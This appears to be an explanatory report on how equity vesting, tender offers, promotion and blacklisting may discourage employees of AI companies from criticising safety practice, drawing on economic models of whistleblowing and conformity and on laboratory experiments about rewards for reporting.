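# How pay, promotion and blacklisting affect criticism of safety practice inside AI companies

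## What an AI company employee can gain or lose by criticising safety practice

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence do most of their own safety checking. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta each test their own models, decide when a model is safe enough to release, and investigate what goes wrong afterwards. Regulators and independent researchers usually see only the part of this work that the company publishes. Employees see much more, so if a team cuts a test short or an executive overrides a warning, an employee may be the only person who can report it.

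The same employees depend on the company for their income and often for much of their savings, because AI companies pay heavily in equity (shares, options or similar claims on the company's value). Their managers influence their promotion, and a later employer may ask those managers for an opinion of them. People have long asked whether, and how strongly, such ties discourage criticism of safety practice in other industries, but the question is fairly new in AI.

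"Safety practice" covers several kinds of work. Before release, teams test a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for a tendency to deceive its users. Executives then decide whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. Security staff protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. When something goes wrong, someone must record it and tell the people who need to know. An employee might think any of this work is careless, too slow or missing.

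### Where an employee can take a concern

Employees raise most criticism first with their manager, in a meeting or in comments on a document. This takes little effort, and the manager can fix a small problem the same day. But the manager will also write the employee's next performance review.

Some companies have a safety committee that reviews test results before a release. It can hear technical objections in detail, but its members are usually colleagues and executives with a stake in the release date. The board of directors sits above the committee and can overrule the chief executive, but most staff never meet the board. Boards vary considerably in their independence. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the company intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the outcome, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration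 Statement* (2026). Anthropic also created a class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, which gives them votes on a few matters but no money.

External disclosure means telling someone outside the company, whether an evaluator, a regulator, the press or the public. An outside evaluator tests models by agreement with the company, so some staff talk to it as part of their job, and it can be hard to tell an authorised answer from an unauthorised disclosure. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but only within its remit. A securities regulator, for instance, can act on false statements to investors but has no general power over careless model testing. Journalists can take up almost any subject, but they can't compel the company to answer or shield a source whom the company identifies by other means.

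Taking a safety concern outside the company makes it more likely that someone independent will act, but it also makes a breach of contract more likely. The employee can't take back what they have disclosed, whereas they could drop a concern they had raised only with a manager.

### From the job offer to the next job

An imaginary researcher joins a private AI company on a cash salary plus a $6 million equity grant spread over four years. The grant is worth $1.5 million a year, which was the average equity pay across OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That average covers both star scientists and office administrators, whose equity differs greatly, so it is only a guide to the scale of the sums involved.

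When the company makes an offer, it sets the researcher's salary, grant size and job level, and asks for a non-disclosure agreement in return. The researcher has more bargaining power at this point than at almost any later one, but probably has no safety concern to bargain about yet.

The researcher's $6 million in equity vests, meaning that it becomes the researcher's own in instalments, and whatever has not yet vested is normally lost when the researcher leaves. Many companies add a vesting cliff, a minimum period of employment before any equity vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the first 25% vests after a year and the rest typically follows monthly or quarterly. Each month of work is worth $125,000 in equity to the imaginary researcher. Dismissal after eleven months would forfeit $1.375 million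 of apparent earnings, while dismissal just after the first anniversary would leave the researcher with $1.5 million. A new employee who notices a problem in month ten therefore has an obvious reason to wait before raising it.

AI companies have been shortening the cliff, the period before a new employee's first equity vests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would drop the cliff. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in summer 2025. OpenAI's explanation, in the words of Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), was that the change would let new employees "take risks without fear of being let go" before their first equity arrived. OpenAI thus came close to conceding that a cliff makes people cautious,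 but the risks it had in mind were probably ambitious projects, and Walker attributes the decision to competition for scarce engineers. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026, according to Mills's *Scoop* (2026), whose source was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned two months before reaching it.

Once the cliff has passed, one might expect the pressure to ease a little every month. It often doesn't, because the value of the remaining equity moves with the company's. For a grant of share units that vests evenly over 48 months, the amount that an employee forfeits by leaving after *m* months is

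loss = original grant × (48 − *m*) / 48 × (price now / price at grant)

Suppose the share price has quadrupled after two years. Half the grant has vested, so the loss on leaving is $6 million × ½ × 4, or $12 million, twice what the entire grant was worth on signing. (For options, which give a right to buy shares at a fixed exercise price, the exercise price must also be subtracted.) Growth on this scale is plausible. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning a staff share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). In November it listed at about $1.4 trillion, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (2026), although some of that increase reflects new money and new shares.

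Most large technology companies review performance once or twice a year, and a manager's rating typically affects an employee's bonus, chances of promotion and any additional equity grant. Each new grant usually has its own vesting schedule, so an employee in good standing may always have unvested equity to lose. Managers also control less visible benefits, such as interesting projects, computing time and places in meetings about releases. Withholding any of these to punish an employee for raising a concern would be retaliation, but it would be difficult to prove because a mediocre rating or a lost project can have many ordinary causes.

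When the researcher leaves, the company may offer severance pay or some other benefit in return for signing an exit agreement. This may include a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even with information that is already public. Vested equity is normally safe by this stage, though for some years OpenAI threatened to cancel it for leavers who refused to sign. People with options often have only a few months after leaving to pay the exercise price, and they may owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell.

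A rival that badly wants the researcher may replace some or all of the $12 million in forfeited equity with a grant of its own. The real cost of quitting over safety is therefore the forfeited equity minus whatever the next employer will pay to make up for it. That cost could be small for a sought-after researcher in a hot market. It rises sharply if other employers or funders blacklist known critics, which here means refusing to take them on, whether they keep a written list or just ask around.

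### Private shares and staff sales

Employees can spend their monthly salary on anything, including a lawyer, but shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. The shares have no public market and the company generally restricts transfers, so an employee can be worth millions on paper and still struggle to pay a tax bill.

Employees usually cash out through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their equity to investors or back to the company. OpenAI completed one worth about $7 billion in August 2026, buying the shares itself from current and former staff at a company valuation of $852 billion. The Chinese financial site 金融界 lists two earlier sales, of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024, and names outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank as past buyers (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). Staff at OpenAI and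 Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

In a tender offer the company typically chooses the date, who may take part and how much each person may sell. Anthropic's February plan, for example, was for "some employees". An employer that pays only in cash doesn't have this control. A researcher with a large vested holding and no other way to sell it has reason to stay on good terms with whoever draws up the list for the next sale, even after leaving. But a company whose staff have held vested shares for years also comes under pressure to let them sell, Javier Avalos, the head of the market-data firm Caplight, told reporters, according to 金融界. And some staff don't want to sell. Anthropic's sale in early 2026 was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors were reportedly willing to buy, possibly because employees expected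 a better price after a listing.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to The Queenslander. Such restrictions, known as lock-ups, are normal after a listing, and the company can influence their terms. Before the listing, Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

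Once a lock-up ends, employees can sell vested shares without an invitation from the company, which gives the company one less way to put pressure on critics. Unvested equity still depends on staying in the job, and at Anthropic it was worth roughly $130 billion, a total that combines figures from slightly different dates. The options on Anthropic's books showed paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested and $46 billion had not. Its final prospectus also lists 1.03 billion restricted stock units (promises to deliver shares later), worth about $85 billion at the offer price. None of these units had met their service condition by November 19. The vested amount does not include shares that staff already owned outright.

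It is much less clear how this wealth is divided among individuals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides the gross value of all the options and units by about 5,300 employees and gets $43.9 million each, but rightly warns that this average doesn't reflect what any employee actually holds. The figure also ignores tax and the cost of exercising options. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Anthropic has not published the distribution, and outside estimates vary widely.

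Length of service probably matters more than rank. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its present staff arrived later. Options from 2023 and before had an average exercise price of 52 cents. An early employee, even a junior one, may therefore have enough vested wealth to retire, while a recent recruit is more likely to have most of a grant still unvested. Early employees would probably speak more freely if fear of forfeiture is what keeps people quiet, but they have the most to lose if the main concern is the effect of bad news on the share price.

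Safety measures can be expensive. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, as EconoTimes also reported, that safeguards against model theft had delayed its frontier training by more than a month. An employee who argues for another month's delay is arguing against colleagues' short-term financial interests as shareholders. Yet a serious accident could cost shareholders far more than the delay would, which gives the same employee a financial reason to report safety problems early, at least inside the company. Once the company is listed, insider-trading law can also bar an employee who knows of a serious undisclosed problem from selling shares until the company discloses it.

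OpenAI had not gone public by late November 2026. 李's *IPO前再套现* reports that it confidentially submitted draft listing papers in June, and The Queenslander gives 2027 as the earliest likely listing date. Its staff still rely mainly on company-run share sales.

Google DeepMind and Meta employees can generally sell vested shares on the open market, subject to insider-trading rules, because Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have long been publicly traded. Both companies publish the median pay of their whole workforce, which reveals little about what AI researchers earn. A few people may be offered enormous sums. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in June 2025 that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief disputed this. Employees of either company who criticise safety practice still have to consider the effect on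 their unvested stock, their relationship with their manager and their next job. But Alphabet's share price also depends on search and advertising, so a safety complaint about one DeepMind model is less likely to reduce a colleague's savings than the same complaint at a company that sells little besides AI.

### What silence can mean

This evidence shows that employees could lose pay or career prospects by criticising safety practice. The central difficulty with the subject is that the evidence doesn't show that people keep quiet to avoid those losses.

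If a company releases a model after a short round of testing and no employee objects in public, some employees may have wanted to object but feared for their equity or careers. Their silence would be a chilling effect, which occurs when people whom nobody has punished keep quiet because they have seen a colleague suffer for speaking or suspect that they would suffer themselves. Other employees may have read the test results and thought them adequate. This is plausible because people tend to join companies whose approach they already find reasonable, and those who change their minds tend to leave.

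Employees may also stay quiet out of loyalty. Someone who thinks the testing was poor may still believe that the company is more careful than its rivals, and that public criticism would mostly help the less careful ones. Some silence is ordinary confidentiality. A security engineer who finds a way to steal a model's weights should keep it from the public until someone has fixed the flaw, and would do so regardless of salary. An employee who says nothing in public may also have argued fiercely inside the company, and may even have won.

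These motives can mix in one person, and outsiders can rarely tell them apart. Someone who resigns shortly after a vesting date might have waited for the money before speaking, or might have changed their mind that month. Asking people directly is of limited help, because those who fear punishment have reason to hide their fear, and those who stayed for the money may prefer to say they stayed out of loyalty. It's more informative to find situations where people come to have less to lose by speaking while the suspected wrongdoing stays the same, and to see whether more of them then speak.

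## What economic models predict about pay and silence

Suppose an employee of an AI company thinks that a planned release needs more testing, and is deciding whether to object. A simple rule brings together the costs of doing so. The employee speaks if

B > q(1 − r)U + L + dV

B is the dollar value the employee puts on speaking, roughly the most they would give up to have the objection heard. The costs of speaking are on the right. Speaking raises the chance of dismissal by q. Dismissal forfeits unvested equity worth U, but a new employer would replace a share r of it. L is the expected loss from missed promotion. V is the vested equity the employee still holds, and d is the fraction by which the criticism lowers its value.

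As an illustration, let U be $3 million, V $5 million, q 0.1, d 0.001 and, for now, L zero. If a rival would replace 80% of the unvested equity (r = 0.8), speaking costs $60,000 (0.1 × 0.2 × $3 million) plus $5,000 (0.001 × $5 million), or $65,000 in total. If no other employer will hire the critic, r falls to zero, which raises the first term to $300,000 and the total to $305,000.

Blacklisting therefore multiplies the deterrent effect of unvested equity, in this case by five. It would also cost the critic future salary, which the rule leaves out. Employees decide based on the r they expect, so a false rumour of blacklisting can discourage criticism as much as a real blacklist.

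The fall in the share price matters little to the employee who speaks out, because the criticism would have to take 1.2% off the company's value to cost them as much as the $60,000 risk of forfeiture. But Anthropic's staff together held options and share units with a gross value of $232.5 billion at the listing price, so a fall of 0.1% would cost them about $230 million. They might well resent a critic who lost only a few thousand dollars.

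Employees in a safety dispute are often unsure they are right, which lowers B. Someone who would give up $200,000 to get a real hazard fixed, but thinks there is only a 30% chance the hazard is real, values speaking at $60,000. That is just below the $65,000 cost, so this employee keeps quiet even in a good job market. Raising the matter with a manager costs less. If it adds only one percentage point to the chance of dismissal, the expected forfeiture is $6,000 and the share price probably doesn't move. A 10% chance of losing all $5 million of vested equity to a clawback would add $500,000 to the cost, more than everything else in the example combined.

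### When savings make dissent affordable

Vested equity that an employee can sell is money to live on after a dismissal as well as something to lose, but the rule counts only the possible loss. People will generally give up more dollars for a principle when they have more. An expected cost of $305,000 is 61% of savings of $500,000 but less than 6% of savings of $5.5 million. Selling also removes the dV term, because the employee's wealth no longer depends on the share price.

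The same grant may therefore discourage an employee from criticizing the company until they sell the shares, and then give them the financial security to speak out. At a private company, the employee may have to wait for a tender offer to sell, even after the shares vest.

Theory alone does not clearly show which effect is stronger. If B rises in proportion to wealth, and nearly all of the employee's wealth is in the company, doubling the share price doubles both sides of the rule and leaves the result unchanged. The ratio of unvested equity to sellable equity would then matter more than the size of either. That ratio is usually highest for recent recruits.

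### Paying a manager who has proof

Equity can discourage criticism even when nobody intends it to, but Friebel and Guriev (2012), in *Whistle‐Blowing and Incentives in Firms*, modelled a company whose top manager deliberately buys silence. Their October 2005 working paper, *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms*, sets out the workings of the model.

A chief executive runs two divisions, each under its own manager. A division that succeeds adds 1 to the company's earnings, and one that fails adds nothing. The harder a manager works, the more likely their division is to succeed. The chief executive sees both results, each manager sees only their own division's result, and investors see only what the chief executive reports.

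Now suppose that one division succeeds and the other fails. True earnings are 1, but the chief executive holds shares that he can sell soon, at a price based on reported earnings, so he is tempted to report 2. The manager of the successful division can't tell that this is false. The manager of the failed division can, because the company cannot have had two successes if hers failed, and she can prove her own result in court. She threatens to publish, and the two of them bargain. If she can secure a fraction γ of their joint gain from her silence, she receives

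payment = γa / (1 − γ(1 − a − b))

where *a* is the fraction of the company's shares that the chief executive may sell early and *b* the fraction that he must hold until the truth comes out.

In Friebel and Guriev's numerical example, *a* is 0.078, *b* is zero and γ is 0.5, which makes the payment for silence about 0.07. The false report raises the value of the chief executive's shares by 0.078. The payment comes out of the company's funds, so he bears only 7.8% of it, or about 0.006, and the other shareholders bear the rest.

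The company's managers also work less hard, because they can now collect something when they fail. In the example, each division's chance of success is 0.31, compared with 0.5 under a contract that rewards the chief executive only for long-term value. The company's final value drops from 0.5 to 0.083, although most of that drop comes from the assumed direct cost of falsifying the accounts.

Friebel and Guriev show that a chief executive can keep a manager silent without waiting for a threat, by agreeing in advance to a bonus linked to the short-term share price. The manager then loses money by telling the truth. Promotion would also work, though the company would end up promoting managers whose divisions had failed. The chief executive might also supervise managers loosely, so that they have misconduct of their own to hide. On this account, share-based pay for middle managers may partly be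 payment for silence. But Friebel and Guriev also cite a rival explanation, that companies grant options to stop staff from leaving, and only data on option grants could distinguish between the two.

A flat hierarchy leaves fewer people with enough information to make a credible complaint. If four units report directly to the chief executive and all of them fail, he can claim three successes and no unit can prove him wrong, because each knows only its own result. If two supervisors oversee two units each, both supervisors see two failures and know that any claim of more than two successes is false. Something similar could happen in an AI company where separate teams test for cyberattack skills, deception and weaknesses in security, and only a few executives see all the results.

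Share-based pay keeps the manager quiet in this model because her evidence would cut reported earnings in half. An ordinary safety complaint, with d at 0.001, would have no such effect. The model fits best where a company hides a failed test, since the employee may then have a document that proves the deception. It fits badly when people disagree about whether two weeks of testing was enough. An employee in that dispute has no proof to sell, the company may have broken no law, and the right answer may never come out, whereas in the model everyone learns the true earnings at the end. Friebel and Guriev's managers also care only about money and effort, so none of them would turn down a payment because someone might get hurt.

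Such bargaining does happen, though employees don't always get the terms they want. Friebel and Guriev describe a Coca-Cola executive, Whitley, who asked for $44.4 million after being laid off, alleging retaliation for raising concerns about accounting fraud. Coca-Cola refused, and the case became public. The company eventually paid Whitley $100,000, plus $140,000 in severance and $300,000 in legal fees, a total of about 1% of the original demand.

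The other case, Enron, bears on whether wealth makes people freer to speak. Top executives at the energy company allegedly cashed in options worth between $35 million and $250 million each before its accounting fraud brought it down. Sherron Watkins, a vice president, began a warning memo to the chairman by asking whether those who "didn't get rich over the last few years" could afford to stay. Watkins raised the alarm without having made a fortune, while the rich kept quiet, which is the reverse of what the wealth effect would suggest. But some of the rich were running the fraud, so they had other reasons for silence. Watkins also kept her warning inside the company, and outsiders learned of it only after the collapse.

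### Agreeing with the boss

A manager who dislikes criticism may never need to pay for silence if the staff have learned to agree. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how staff can learn to agree even when the manager wants the truth. The cause is subjective evaluation, in which the manager rates work by opinion because no objective measure exists.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss wants to estimate some quantity, such as the best setting for a design. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to produce a better one. The boss can't see how hard the employee worked, and nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss can only compare the two estimates and pay more when they are close. This rewards effort, because a careful estimate will on average be closer to the boss's than a careless one. But the employee can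 earn the same reward by finding out what the boss thinks and moving the estimate towards it.

Suppose an evaluator's tests suggest a 30% chance that a new model could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, and the evaluator knows that the head of the department puts the chance at 5%. If the head rates evaluators on the soundness of their judgement, a report of 10% will seem sounder than one of 30%. The evaluator might not feel dishonest reporting 10%, since the head's opinion is some evidence about the truth and should carry some weight. But the report becomes biased if the evaluator gives that opinion more weight than it deserves.

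Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the desire to conform is likely to push firms towards centralised decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms need not give up incentive pay, because a well-designed contract can make the worker both work hard and report truthfully. In their view, conformity comes from badly designed contracts.

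This model suits safety disputes better than the bribery model does, because it assumes uncertain facts and requires no wrongdoing. Its weakness is that it assumes the truth never emerges. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) presents a related model in which the truth does emerge, much as clinical trials eventually reveal whether a drug company understood its drug. The worker benefits only if the firm's final estimate turns out to be close to the true value, which removes the reason to flatter. An AI company could likewise judge evaluators by how well their forecasts matched later incidents, at least for common failures such as users getting round a safeguard. This would work much less well for rare disasters, because a hazard with a 1% chance of occurring will usually not occur, whether or not the evaluator was right to warn of it.

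A post on Overcoming Bias raises a different objection to Prendergast's model. In the model, a boss should hide any opinion until the employee reports, since an employee who already knows the boss's estimate can collect the reward without doing the work. Yet the bosses of real yes-men tend to make their opinions plain. The post suggests that these bosses' own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them, so the bosses want agreement more than information. If so, the pressure to conform would be stronger than the model implies. For example, a chief executive who announces a release date before the tests finish shows evaluators which result is welcome.

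### Promotion and reputation

The worked example set L, the loss from missed promotion, at zero, but it could be large. If a promotion is worth $1 million and an objection lowers the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, L is $200,000, about three times the example's total cost of $65,000.

Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, studied employees who compete for promotion by making investment decisions based on private information. These employees agree too readily with their supervisor when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. Both conditions seem common in AI safety, where executives may hold firm views about risk and a decision to shorten a test may have no visible result for years. The remedies Nyman and Cummins list include having a committee evaluate employees and comparing people who do similar tasks. They also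 list a bigger pay rise on promotion, which is surprising because one might expect a larger prize to make people more cautious. In the published version, *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins (2013) found that the threat of conformity can reduce incentives to zero or push them above the efficient level.

Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argued that firms respond to biased supervisors by making pay depend less on performance ratings and by using bureaucratic procedures to allocate rewards. Fixed pay scales and promotion rules give a critic less to fear from a manager, though they look wasteful when that manager can see who deserves more.

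Employees also care about what future employers will think of them. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) sets out the standard model of these career concerns, in which no contract links pay to results. Employers infer ability from past results and set the next wage accordingly, so employees have reason to take hidden actions that make today's results look good. Holmström found that this can help or harm the firm, depending on how well the employee's interest in a reputation matches the firm's interest in profit. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) later corrected some of the mathematics without changing the main results. A researcher whose reputation depends on shipping models would have reason to play down a problem that delays one, while a researcher known for finding dangerous flaws would have reason to look for more.

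The economist Andrea Prat distinguished between observing the consequences of an expert's action and observing the action itself, and found that observing the action can make experts conform. Colleagues see an objection to a release at once, while its consequences may never become clear. But a reputation for independence can be valuable too. In Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a person whose information may be better than others realise can defy an instruction to appear able. L would then be negative, and ambition would encourage criticism. A reader of the Overcoming Bias post reported something like this in engineering workplaces, where disagreeing with management had seemed more fashionable than agreeing.

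Holmström's model treats ability as a single quantity that shows up in a person's output. People in a safety dispute often disagree about what good output is. One AI company might see a researcher who delayed a release as obstructive, while another might hire the researcher for that reason. Career concerns therefore discourage criticism most where the likely employers share a view of safety, even if none of them keeps a blacklist.

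### Threats and missing complaints

A board or regulator has to decide what to conclude when few employees complain. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between someone who may misbehave, a monitor who sees whether they do, and a principal who decides whether to intervene. The monitor can send the principal a message but can't prove what it says. The person being monitored can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

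If a regulator inspects a company whenever an employee complains and never otherwise, this policy can help a manager stop complaints altogether. An inspection reveals that someone complained, so the manager can threaten to retaliate after any inspection. If the threat works, employees stay silent, no inspection follows, and the manager never has to carry it out.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the principal weaken the link between complaint and intervention. Suppose, again for illustration, that the principal is a regulator who inspects 30% of the time when nobody has complained and 70% of the time when somebody has. If retaliation would cost an employee $300,000, complaining now adds 0.4 × $300,000, or $120,000, to the employee's expected loss, instead of the full $300,000. The manager's threat also becomes harder to sustain, because it requires punishing loyal employees after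 30% of quiet periods. But the regulator wastes some inspections and leaves some genuine complaints unanswered.

Intimidation also makes silence weaker evidence that a company is safe. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. If employees who see a problem report it 90% of the time, and never report one that doesn't exist, silence lowers that probability to about 9%. If intimidation cuts the reporting rate to 10%, silence lowers it only to about 47%. A rise in complaints after a new protection is introduced is also ambiguous, because safety practice may have worsened or employees may be less afraid to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a principal can still use complaints to evaluate a policy if the policy's design accounts for its effect on who complains.

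The monitor in their model knows whether misconduct took place, and the principal has the power to intervene. An AI employee who is worried about a test may not know how dangerous the AI model is or whether anyone has broken a rule, and there may be no regulator with authority over the matter. Random inspections would also do little to hide the identity of an employee whose complaint contains details that only four people knew. The idea could still work on a smaller scale. If an outside evaluator routinely interviews everyone on a testing team, the company learns little from seeing that someone was interviewed.

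Having several potential complainants doesn't necessarily help. Pei and Strulovici's *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019) models victims who are each more willing to report if the others are likely to report too. When the punishment for conviction is very heavy relative to what the offender gains, this need to coordinate can make reports almost uninformative and leave crime common. One remedy the paper proposes is a lighter punishment. Its results on credibility may not carry over to AI companies, because it models abuse of particular people, whereas a dangerous AI model mostly threatens outsiders. But employees are probably also more willing to object if they expect others to join them, since ten who sign the same objection are harder to dismiss than one, so q is likely to be lower for each of them.

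### Who joins and who stays

There can also be little criticism inside a company because the people who would have objected have left or never applied. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) shows how a firm develops shared beliefs, often without intending to. Managers screen applicants, applicants choose employers whose views they like, and colleagues then learn from the same experience under the manager's direction. In the model, agreement is strongest among the people who matter most to the firm. It is also stronger in firms that have lasted and done well, if their employees make important decisions and their manager has strong beliefs.

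Staff turnover could quickly reduce internal doubt about safety. Consider a hypothetical company of 100 people, of whom 30 doubt its approach to safety. Each year half of the doubters and 10% of the others leave, and a tenth of their replacements are doubters. The company has about 17 doubters after one year and about 10 after two. A staff survey would show confidence in safety rising from 70% to 90% over those two years, even though nobody was punished and safety practice stayed the same.

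Unvested equity discourages people from leaving as well as from speaking. In the worked example, the expected loss from speaking was $60,000 of unvested equity when a rival would replace 80% of it. Resigning forfeits the unreplaced part for certain, which is $600,000. An employee who thinks only of money would therefore object long before quitting, and would do neither if the cause seemed worth less than $65,000. Large grants may keep some doubters who would otherwise have left, so the company can have more private disagreement than if it paid only in cash, but perhaps no more open criticism.

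Firms may select like-minded employees for benign reasons. In an earlier version of the same article, Van den Steen explained that people prefer colleagues who share their beliefs because they trust them to make the right decisions, and that shared beliefs reduce conflict within the firm. But from an outsider's point of view, firms on average invest too much in making their employees think alike. For an AI company, the outsider could be anyone whom a model might harm and who would have benefited from a few stubborn doubters on the testing team.

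Even employees who stay may agree less than they appear to. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, showed that people may enforce a norm that goes against their own beliefs, and that such norms are more likely in attractive organisations. Very high pay and prestigious work would seem to make a company attractive in this sense, so a new employee who questions a release might meet disapproval from colleagues who privately share those doubts.

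## Experiments on pay, social disapproval and reporting

Experimenters can test predictions like these by randomly assigning people to groups, varying one feature of pay or protection between the groups, and counting how many people in each group report the same wrongdoing. With random assignment, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment rather than to the kind of people in them. Data from real companies rarely allow that conclusion, because companies choose whom to pay in shares and employees choose where to work.

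This control makes the experiments less realistic. The participants have mostly been students, accountants and managers, and no experimenter set out to recruit AI researchers. Participants risk a few dollars or only imagine a risk, and they usually know for certain that someone has broken a rule. Except in one field experiment in Afghanistan, they don't have to work the next day beside the person they reported. The results are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size at a company where an employee could lose millions.

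### Shares that an employee cannot sell

The decision rule for speaking includes what an employee loses by criticising the company, but an employee can also lose money by staying silent. Suppose an employee holds $5 million of shares that nobody can sell for four years. Reporting a hidden fault now would lower the share price by 2%, which would cost the employee $100,000. If everyone keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that the fault causes an accident and the price falls by 40%, so the expected loss from silence is 0.3 × 0.4 × $5 million, or $600,000. An employee who cares only about money should report. If the employee could sell tomorrow, silence would cost almost nothing, because whoever bought the shares would bear the later loss.

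This argument implies that long-held equity should encourage reporting, provided the employee keeps the shares afterwards. If the shares are unvested and reporting adds ten percentage points to the chance of dismissal, the expected loss from reporting rises by about $490,000, to nearly as much as the expected loss from staying silent. The argument also weakens if the employee expects a colleague to report instead.

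Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, found that when a large reward for whistleblowing was available, managers with restricted stock, which they could not yet sell, were more likely to report than managers with unrestricted stock. Without a large reward, however, restricted stock could make a whistleblowing system less effective. A likely reason is that holders of restricted stock cannot sell before their report lowers the share price, and only the reward compensates them for the loss. AI employees who think a model needed more testing can seldom expect such a reward, so the finding about restricted stock without a large reward is probably more relevant to them.

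How long employees must wait for their equity to vest also matters, as does whether the equity is worth anything. For *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received stock options, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a department manager who discovers that the division manager is inflating earnings by recording expenses as assets. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay, and the first quarter of them vests either the next day or in four years, depending on the version. The share price is always $30, but the options allow a purchase at either $20, which makes them valuable, or $40, which makes them worthless for now. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

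The average rating for willingness to report was 6.04 among people with valuable options about to vest and 5.49 among those with valuable options four years from vesting. With worthless options the order was reversed, at 5.45 for those about to vest and 5.80 for those four years away. A recent recruit at a fast-growing AI company is closest to the people with valuable options four years from vesting. Their lower willingness to report is contrary to the argument that long-held equity encourages reporting.

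The evidence for these differences is weak. Vesting and price together explained less than 2% of the variation in ratings. Scheetz and colleagues put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at 3.4%, but they used one-tailed tests, which count a difference in one direction only. With an ordinary two-tailed test, it would be about 7%, above the usual limit of 5%. The hotline was also anonymous, so participants had little reason to fear dismissal, and that fear is the main reason unvested equity could keep a real employee from reporting.

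Scheetz and colleagues compared the option holders with 216 other salaried employees. The option holders gave an average rating of 5.69 and the other employees 5.85, a difference that was not statistically significant, so holding options did not seem to make people more or less willing to speak up. This is a weak test, though, because 57% of the comparison group had also held options at some time.

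Of the participants whose options vested the next day, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud (the manuscript's introduction gives the figure as half), and 85% recognised that this was insider trading. Those who intended to sell were no more likely than others to say they would report. This counts against the explanation that people with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report because they could wait a day, sell, and then report without losing money. Staff at a private AI company could seldom sell their stock this quickly.

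*Restricted Stock is on the Rise (2022)* reports that longer vesting periods were associated with more whistleblowing among people in public companies and less among people in private ones. If the same is true in AI, long vesting would discourage reporting more at a private company such as OpenAI than at a publicly traded one such as Meta. These effects are so small and variable that nobody could predict from a grant's size alone whether its holder will speak up.

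### Rewards and the opinion of strangers

Offering rewards is a simpler way to test whether money affects reporting at all. For *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran 27 sessions with 471 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They grouped some participants into "firms" of one manager and two employees, who first earned money together on team tasks so that they would feel some loyalty to one another. Six other participants in each session played the public.

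The manager could double the firm's shared fund either by solving difficult multiplication problems or by breaking the law. Employees shared half of the fund, so they gained if the manager broke the law, while each member of the public lost $1. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and did not repay the public. In some sessions, an employee who reported received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50.

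Butler and colleagues also varied what the public knew and could do. In some sessions, members of the public knew that law-breaking took money from them. In some, they could send a whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and employees knew this before deciding whether to report. The percentages of employees willing to report were as follows.

| | Public unaware of its loss | Public aware of its loss |
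|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| Reward, no faces | 59% | 21% |
| No reward, faces | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and faces | 40% | 57% |

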